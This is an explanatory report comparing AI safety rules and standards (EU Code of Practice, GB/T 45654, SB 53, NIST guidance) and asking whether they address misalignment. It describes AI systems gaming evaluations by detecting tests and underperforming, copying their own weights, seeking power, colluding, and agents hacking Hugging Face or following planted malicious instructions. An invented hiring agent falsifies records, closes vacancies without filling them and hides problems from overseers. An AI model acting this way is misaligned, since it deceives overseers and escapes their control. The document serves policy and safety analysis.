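The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* ties the high-risk requirements to a system's intended purpose. This works for software that ranks job applicants but works badly for a model that can also write poetry and search code for security flaws, because the developer cannot foresee everything customers will use it for.

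If a company builds hiring software on such a model, the high-risk rules apply to the software and to the company that sells it. The model's developer must instead document the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives the legal definition, which limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took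 more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations.

The words "specific to" exclude many risks. For example, much weaker models can also rank applicants unfairly, so a provider can argue that bias is not a systemic risk even when it affects millions of people.

### From identification to acceptance

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for providers of the most advanced models. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-step process. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this process before putting the model on the market.

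The provider compiles its own list of possible risks, which must include four that the Code specifies. An appendix, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines these four.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making it easier for people to carry out attacks with such weapons, or to cause accidents |
| Loss of control | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
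| Cyber offence | Enabling large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding security flaws automatically |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

For each risk, the provider describes scenarios in which it could happen. It then gathers outside information such as incident records, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search.

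The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Severe harms whose probability nobody knows are still a problem, but the provider's decision depends less on probability than it does under prEN 18228, the risk management draft for high-risk systems. For each specified risk, the provider has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.

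In an invented example, a provider tests how often its new model can complete a forbidden task without a monitoring program detecting it. Models that succeed in up to 10% of attempts belong in tier 1, those that succeed in up to 50% in tier 2, and the rest in tier 3. The new model succeeds in 7%, which would put it in tier 1. But the Code requires a safety margin for errors, including tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. If the provider's earlier tests measured only half of a model's true success rate, the provider should allow for a rate of 14% and apply the safeguards for tier 2.

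METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example written by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, also sets tiers by capability and describes the safeguards required at each tier.

A provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. Because the rule covers development, a provider might have to stop work on a model that nobody outside the company has used.

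As in prEN 18228, the provider sets its own limits, but it has to justify them to the European Commission's AI Office. In a report on each model, it explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the provider normally has to update the report every six months. It also has to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning.

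The deadline for a first report of an incident depends on the harm. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death. The Code explicitly includes among these breaches cases where a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of secure storage.

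### The wording on misalignment

The Code's appendix lists ten "model propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways, that could lead to systemic risk. The first two are "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights)". Later entries include "lawlessness", "harmful resistance to goal modification", "power-seeking" and "colluding" with other AI systems. The Code itself puts "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks, presumably to avoid implying that a model has human motives. The list also covers more familiar faults, such as discriminatory bias and making things up.

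A provider has to consider these tendencies when it looks for systemic risks, but it does not have to prove that its model is aligned. A misaligned model could still be acceptable if it were too weak to do much harm or if the safeguards around it worked.

Providers must also tell the AI Office how they intend the model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. For a general-purpose model, this description partly replaces the statement of intended purpose. It is also more useful for finding unintended goals, because evaluators can compare it with the model's behaviour across many tasks.

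The Code covers models that can recognise a test. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce this risk during evaluations, and show that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to show this for a model that behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, and the Code does not prescribe one.

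In JTC 21's drafts, "state of the art" means accepted good practice. In the Code it means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice, so providers will often have to use methods that are still experimental. But a provider and the AI Office may disagree about where the forefront is, and it will have moved by the time the provider releases its next model.

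### Who drafted and signed the Code

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and nine of them were responsible for the safety chapter. The chapter's three chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has often warned about loss of control; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Several of the vice-chairs also work on risks from advanced AI. Their expertise probably explains much of the difference from JTC 21's standards, since few alignment specialists seem to work on those.

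The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over three rounds of consultation.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

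A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission expects such a provider to explain how its own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that it may get more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office can revise the Code more easily than JTC 21 can revise a standard, but it must invite signatories to sign each new version, and they can refuse.

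### The dispute over lobbying

In spring 2025, before the Code was final, *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which most of the nearly 400 approved organisations could not attend. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

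Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be true, because the developers were a minority of the participants but had better access to the people writing the text.

The main example is "large-scale, illegal discrimination," which the second draft treated as a systemic risk that every provider had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it optional. In the final Code, non-discrimination is one of many examples providers draw on when compiling their own lists of risks. It is not one of the four specified risks that every provider must assess, which still include loss of control.

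The European Commission did not reply to the investigators before they published. It has elsewhere described the drafting as "an inclusive and transparent process", and its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) openly announced a workshop for developers. The introduction to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the drafters mainly streamlined, clarified and simplified the text.

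The change could also be defended on legal grounds, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and even simple software can discriminate. The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The complaint about access is stronger, because the drafters needed to hear from the companies that test these models but could have shared the minutes with everyone else.

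### When standards for models might arrive

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, the Commission must request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay" and for general-purpose models "as applicable". Providers can rely on a code until a harmonised standard exists.

The Commission has chosen to try the Code before it requests standards for AI models. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in the MLex article *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The Commission seems not to have requested any by early December 2026, and it still describes the standards under development as only for high-risk systems.

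The 2030 estimate is plausible. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from the first request to citation, so at the same pace a request in January 2027 would produce a cited standard in mid-2030. That would be fast, since European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's standardisation rules to cut the average to four years. The Commission could adopt common specifications for models in the meantime.

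There are good reasons to wait. A standard written now might require tests that models soon learn to recognise, and the Code is still hard to interpret. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret only one of the safety chapter's ten commitments, the one on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories also discuss the Code with the AI Office in a taskforce, whose July 2026 meeting covered systemic risk, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

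The Code already faces a serious test. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

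Uuk also describes an open letter in which several research and campaign groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying test results. The Code's chairs had raised a similar concern when they published the safety chapter, and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

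### China's tests of content

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, mostly defines safety as control over content. It took effect in November 2025 and is based on TC260-003, a 2024 document from the national committee on cybersecurity standards. An annex lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The first group includes calls to overthrow the government, terrorism and pornography.

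Unlike the EU texts, the Chinese standard sets pass marks.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
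| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

These tests are easy to repeat, and the last one discourages providers from making a model safe by having it refuse everything. But an overall score can hide a serious weakness. If 50 of the 1,000 test questions concern one risk and the model gets all 50 wrong, it can still score 95% and pass. The tests also reveal little about agents, since an agent could give 1,000 acceptable answers and still delete a customer's files.

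The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But in practice, companies that offer chatbots to the public in China need to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard describes what that assessment should cover.

Several Chinese documents address loss of control. TC260-003 advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for this. The same committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a voluntary framework for frontier models with "red lines" that a model should not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.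 These frameworks are closer to the EU Code than GB/T 45654 is, but they are guidance and lack that standard's pass marks.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Any of these developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

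In the framework, a developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and accepted industry best practices, but the law does not specify which ones. A developer could satisfy this requirement by citing ISO/IEC 42001, which does not specifically address a model evading control. Still, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does not follow its own framework, so a voluntary standard can become partly enforceable once a developer promises to use it.

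SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that finds such behaviour only in tests of this kind may therefore not have to report it as an incident.

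### NIST, CAISI and the White House Accord

At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models and develops ways to measure them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and now concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

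NIST's draft guidance on powerful models, last revised in January 2025, also concerns people who use a model to do harm. Another NIST draft, from January 2026, covers how to run automated benchmark tests of language models. Both are voluntary, and neither limits how much risk a model may pose.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026, could add more specific requirements. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

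The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. "Internal controls" could mean anything from keeping records to preventing a model from copying itself, and how the standards define the term will determine whether the audits cover loss of control. Meta and Nvidia have joined the Accord but have not signed the EU Code, so the Accord may become the more important text for them.

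The table compares the main specifications as they stood in early December 2026.

| Specification | Definition of the danger | Required evidence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Systemic risk, always including loss of control and three other specified risks | Model evaluations, capability tiers, a justified decision to proceed and a report to the AI Office | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties, without a presumption of conformity |
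| GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 risks, mostly from illegal or harmful content | Samples of training data and answers that meet numerical pass marks | Recommended standard that supports a compulsory security assessment |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including a model that evades control | A published framework, risk assessments and incident reports | Binding law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
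| NIST and CAISI guidance | Mainly misuse and threats to national security | Suggested evaluations and documentation | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Not yet clear from the planned standards for internal controls | Outside audits, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary commitments |

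## Whether the standards help or sideline work on alignment

The EU's Code of Practice makes providers of the most capable models consider misalignment, but the word "misalignment" does not appear in the public pages of prEN 18228, the draft on risk management for high-risk systems. How much this matters depends on what standards can do for alignment, a question researchers took up before JTC 21 existed.

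### The case for taking part early

Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) made the first full case that people worried about advanced AI should help write standards. Standards could spread safe practices around the world. They could also help rival laboratories trust each other, because each would know what the others had committed to.

Evidence from other fields suggests that companies will accept large costs to follow a voluntary standard if it improves their reputation with regulators. By 2017, companies held nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and more than 360,000 for ISO 14001, on environmental management. Certification for ISO 14001 could cost over $100,000 per facility.

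Cihon suggested a standard for the AI research process. Before starting a project, researchers would write down a precise specification of the system, the measures they had taken to make it robust, and how they would check it. Software could show them this checklist before it let them train a model. Later versions could add certificates for laboratories and, for the riskiest projects, monitoring of large computing resources.

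Cihon did not expect this to happen by itself. Some standards need no enforcement. Companies follow phone standards, for example, because a phone is more useful when it can call more people. A safety standard is more like a pollution rule, which each company would prefer its competitors to follow. Customers also rarely see basic research, so they can't reward a laboratory for doing it safely. And ISO 14001 had not solved the world's environmental problems, despite the many certificates issued under it.

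Seven years later, the route Cihon proposed for influencing standards has worked better than the content of the standards. Cihon advised researchers to start with a technical report that SC 42 was preparing on the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 published it as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, and CEN and CENELEC later adopted it, so anyone who influenced the SC 42 text also influenced a European document. But that series mostly concerns what happens when inputs change, and barely addresses what goal a system has learned. No standards body seems to have published a safety standard for AI research like the one in the 2019 proposal. The EU Code comes closest, because it covers development as well as sale, and it exists because a law called for it.

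The laboratories have also been slow to take part, and standards cannot spread alignment practice until someone writes it into them. In 2019, Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that feeds into SC 42. Google was the only developer of today's leading models on Corporate Europe Observatory's list of companies on JTC 21. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) still used the 2019 description of international work on AI standards as mainly about market efficiency and ethical concerns.

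### The state-of-the-art clause

Clause 3.2.7 of CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft defines the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. The term has the same meaning in the Commission's request.

The clause makes new methods easy to reject, though it does not ban them. Suppose an expert proposes that providers check agents for deception with interpretability tools, which look inside a model for the causes of its output. Another expert can object that these tools are still experimental. That objection may keep them out of the requirements, even if both experts think they would work better than anything in the draft. A provider that did not use the tools can later cite the same definition to defend itself to an authority.

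The definition of the state of the art describes technical capability "at a given time", so it can also raise the requirements as practice improves, which few other parts of a standard can do. According to the draft's introduction, a provider takes the state of the art into account when it decides whether a system is suitable for the market. If most companies that sell agents test them for unintended goals by 2029, a provider that doesn't will find its decision harder to defend, even if JTC 21 hasn't revised the standard.

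The quickest way past the filter on experimental methods is to apply an established method to a new danger. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists several methods that other industries already accept, such as the fishbone diagram. An engineer writes an unwanted event at the "head" of the diagram and draws its possible causes as branches off a spine. If the event is "agent closes vacancies without filling them", one branch might be a training reward based on the number of vacancies closed.

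A new method needs more work before it can enter a standard. Researchers have to turn it into a procedure that another team can follow, show that different teams get similar results, and find out when it fails. Several companies then have to use it routinely, because a paper from one laboratory does not make it accepted practice. At that point an expert can propose it for a standard, or SC 42 can describe it in a technical report first, as it did for AI in safety functions. Organisations can also write a specification themselves and apply for the right to submit it to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. National bodies had approved more than 100 standards this way when Cihon wrote.

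The wording of a requirement also affects whether it helps alignment work. The European Commission describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, so a requirement to use interpretability tools would fit that description badly. A limit on how often an agent may take forbidden actions in an independent test would fit better, and a provider could use interpretability tools to meet it.

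If an alignment method takes five years to pass this filter, companies will by then be selling models very different from the ones researchers tested it on. Bisconti and Galisai suggest a stopgap for cases where nobody knows the right safety threshold. A standard could require providers to release a system to a few users first, with safeguards, and watch for early signs of harm before releasing it more widely.

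A method can also lose its value after a committee accepts it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the AI Act treats a system as compliant if it meets the specification, and does not consider what else changes when developers adapt the system to comply. If developers train an agent until it passes a standard test, it may learn little beyond how to pass that test.

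It is harder to show that the standards take money or people away from alignment research, because they apply to makers of products such as hiring software, most of whom do no such research. The laboratories that do it mainly follow the Code. Complacency is a more plausible harm. An employer who buys an agent that conforms to a cited standard may assume that somebody has checked what goal it learned.

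### A catalogue for standards writers

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI so that committees could paste it into standards. They placed the entries in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change them without giving credit. Each entry only describes a source of risk or a measure against one, and the committee decides when providers must act on it.

They accept the Commission's definition of the state of the art, but apply it separately to problems and remedies. They consider knowledge of the risk sources already part of the state of the art, but not some of the remedies, which they label "Experimental". The table summarises their chapter on agents.

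| Subject | Sources of risk | Measures in the same chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Meeting the letter of a task but not its purpose, tampering with rewards or measurements, goal misgeneralisation | Making the system uncertain about its goals (experimental) |
| Deception | Misleading people because it serves the system's goal, or because the system has learned something false | Testing for truthful answers; interpretability tools (experimental) |
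| Situational awareness | Recognising a test, underperforming on purpose | Benchmarks of whether a model can recognise a test |
| Self-proliferation | Copying itself to other computers | Testing whether it can do so (experimental) |
| Persuasion | Convincing users of false information | None |

The chapter has 12 entries on sources of risk and only five on measures, three of them experimental. The other two assess a problem without fixing it. Other chapters add general measures such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

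If JTC 21 shared this view of the state of the art, providers would have to look for unintended goals now, even though no accepted method reliably removes them. A provider that found a serious risk and could not reduce it to an acceptable level would have to limit what the agent can do or keep it off the market.

The argument is convincing for goal misgeneralisation, which researchers have demonstrated in experiments. It was less convincing for self-proliferation in 2024. But the definition also refers to findings from "experience", and after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, providers can hardly dismiss the risk of agents breaking into other systems as speculation.

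None of the definitions in the public pages of prEN 18228 comes from the catalogue, and the draft's bibliography is not public. Annex A, which gives examples of hazards, would be a natural place for the catalogue's entries. Even the finished standard might not show whether JTC 21 used them, because the committee would not have to name its source. The Code's description of a model that detects a test and underperforms closely matches one of the entries, but both could be based on the same research.

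*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach by adapting NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for developers of general-purpose models. A company can use this profile without waiting for a committee, but it would be difficult to turn into a harmonised standard because ISO/IEC 23894 uses the organisational definition of risk.

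### Alignment and safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue instead, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, that talk of alignment weakens safety methods that already work. They write about military AI and the laboratories' own safety frameworks, not European standards, but the standards use the same terms.

One of their examples is the safety case, an engineering term for a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument starts from a limit on risk that society has already accepted. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set that limit. They also criticise frameworks that promise a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number. By contrast, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power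 should cause at most about one death a year per 10,000 people. Engineers can check a reactor against that limit, even though it may be too high.

Khlaaf and West's deeper objection is that alignment concerns what a system intends, while safety concerns the harm it does. The two are hard to separate, because their own definition of safety is preventing harmful effects on a system's surroundings, "including due to the system intent itself". That definition covers an agent that harms people while pursuing the wrong goal.

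Ordinary engineering can also find some unintended goals. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does its job in real use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring agent's specification requires it to close 95% of vacancies within 30 days. In a trial with 1,000 vacancies, it closes 960 on time, but 90 of those without hiring anyone. The agent passes verification because it closed 96% of the vacancies, but validation shows that it filled only 87%. An engineer would investigate that difference even without knowing about alignment.

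This stops working if the agent records the 90 vacancies as filled. Safety engineers are used to faulty sensors, but a faulty sensor doesn't usually err in whatever way makes the results look best. They could learn about that kind of error from alignment research.

The risk management draft, prEN 18228, mostly avoids the vocabulary that Khlaaf and West criticise, because JTC 21 took terms such as "hazard" from product safety. Their criticism applies more to the Code, because its tiers depend on a model's capabilities rather than on a particular use. But traditional vocabulary does not address their main complaint, that companies decide how much risk the public has to bear, because providers that follow the draft also set their own limits.

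Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology also draws on safety engineering in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but focuses on the whole system of machines, people and organisations. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe treats safety as a property of that system, so testing the model alone can't establish it. In the hiring example, a manager who judges recruiters by the number of open vacancies would be part of what makes the system unsafe.

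### Who should judge harm to rights

An AI system can treat people unfairly without having an unintended goal. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, doubt that standards bodies are the right place to decide what is unfair. Deciding how much bias is acceptable, for example, means choosing between competing interests, and technical experts have no democratic mandate to do that. More diverse groups also struggle with such decisions. The EU's 52-member expert group on AI worked on ethics guidelines for nine months and could not agree on which uses of AI to rule out.

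They expected standards bodies to avoid such choices and rely on existing laws and treaties. ISO had done this with ISO 26000, its standard on social responsibility. ISO's committee on consumer policy wanted a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group with members from business, labour and civil society objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, and ISO published guidance that cannot be used for certification.

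The risk management draft largely fits this prediction. It sets no acceptable level of risk, and it discusses fundamental rights at length only in an annex that contains no requirements. It even takes its definition of "international norms of behaviour" from ISO 26000, and that definition refers readers back to international law.

Laux and colleagues propose that standards require "ethical disclosure by default". Providers would have to run a minimum set of tests and publish the results, and people with a legitimate say would then make the difficult choices locally. For example, the provider of a hiring agent might report how often it passes over disabled applicants, and an employer and its works council could decide whether to use the agent.

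This suits harms that fall on the people who make the decision or the people they represent. A works council cannot accept, on everyone else's behalf, the risk that an agent breaks into another company's computers. Alignment researchers would still benefit from the same published tests, because they also need to know how an agent behaves in situations its developers did not advertise.

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue more broadly in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023) that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because safety also depends on who holds power over these systems and whose interests count. The Weizenbaum Institute similarly warns that the AI Act's heavy reliance on private standards bodies limits democratic oversight.

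JTC 21 has not ignored rights in favour of alignment. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways by taking an active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. No comparable intervention is visible for alignment. Still, the committee's attention to rights did not give it the authority to settle disputes about them.

People who disagree about alignment can still agree about who should decide which risks are acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues, who want alignment in the standards, think neither a company's safety team nor its managers should make that moral judgement alone. Khlaaf and West cite Starr for much the same view, that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and others should decide whether to accept it.

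### An agent with the wrong goal

The table uses the hiring agent that learned to keep the number of open vacancies low, instead of filling them, to show what the different clauses could catch. It lists five things the agent might do once an employer starts using it. For most of the clauses, only the headings are public, so the third column is partly inferred from the AI Act.

| What the agent does | Where the provider could catch it | Evidence that would probably be enough | What the provider could still miss |
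|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over deaf applicants, because arranging an interpreter takes time | Identification of hazards and testing (prEN 18228, clauses 6.2.4 and 8) | Similar selection rates for deaf and hearing applicants | The goal behind the behaviour |
| Closes vacancies without filling them | Accuracy (Article 15) | The share of vacancies that end in a hire | A wrong goal that leaves this number unchanged |
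| Records empty vacancies as filled | Logging (prEN 18229-1) and review of information after sale (clause 12.3) | Complete logs and a regular review | False entries that nobody compares with the payroll |
| Behaves better when it recognises a test | Testing in real-world conditions (clause 8.3) | Similar results in the laboratory and in a trial | Rare actions, or an agent that recognises the trial |
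| Leaves problems out of its reports, so that nobody stops it | Human oversight (Article 14) | Trained recruiters and a working stop button | Problems that the recruiters never hear about |

The unfair treatment of deaf applicants is the easiest problem to fix, because it is clearly a harm under the draft. The provider could add more deaf applicants to the training data until the selection rates match. But the agent would still be optimizing to close vacancies quickly, and might next pass over people who cannot start for three months, including many on parental leave. The provider would have to find each of these harms separately.

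Closing empty vacancies is a clearer sign that the system has the wrong goal, but it may never appear in the risk file. Employers can usually withdraw a vacancy without violating anyone's rights, and the draft does not count the employer's own losses as risks. The accuracy standard might cover the problem better, because the Commission defines accuracy in terms of the task the system was designed for.

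A trial in real-world conditions is probably the best protection against an agent that recognises tests. CEN-CENELEC defines such a trial as temporary testing in the intended context of use, outside a laboratory. The agent would deal with real applicants and real vacancies, so it would have fewer clues that it was being tested. It might still find some, because participants may have to give informed consent and the agent could read about the trial in an applicant's email. The trial would also expose those applicants to whatever the agent does wrong.

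The draft defines a "serious incident" by its outcome: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination against deaf applicants could qualify. A false entry in the records would qualify only if it led to one of these outcomes, although it is better evidence of what the agent might do with greater access.

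The provider could test for the goal directly by giving the agent 200 vacancies for which no applicant is suitable and counting how many it closes. An agent with the intended goal would leave them open or ask a recruiter for help. Any laboratory could repeat the test, and it uses only ordinary software testing, so the state-of-the-art clause is no obstacle. However, an agent that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

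### What the texts forbid and what they do not require

Nothing in the public texts forbids a provider from running this test, or JTC 21 from requiring it for agents in high-risk uses. But under the European Commission's request, a standard may not contradict the Act's purpose or scope, so JTC 21 could not use a standard to regulate every general-purpose model.

However, the request lets a harmonised standard include clauses that providers do not need for compliance with the Act, as long as the standard clearly separates them from the rest. JTC 21 could use such clauses to describe alignment tests that are not yet accepted practice. Providers could ignore these tests without losing the presumption of conformity, but those that tried them would produce the experience that a method needs to become accepted.

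The law does forbid some of the agent's behaviour. Discrimination against deaf applicants is illegal whatever goal caused it, and a provider may not sell a high-risk system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But no public clause explicitly requires a provider to search for unintended goals, to create situations where the intended and learned goals lead to different behaviour, or to report an agent that falsifies its records.

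JTC 21 could fill these gaps without a change to the Act. It could add an example of an unintended goal to Annex A of prEN 18228, if the annex doesn't already have one, and put the test with unsuitable applicants into Part 5 of the prEN 18229 series, which covers robustness. Part 5 is still at an early stage, so an expert could propose the test before the committee settles on a first text.
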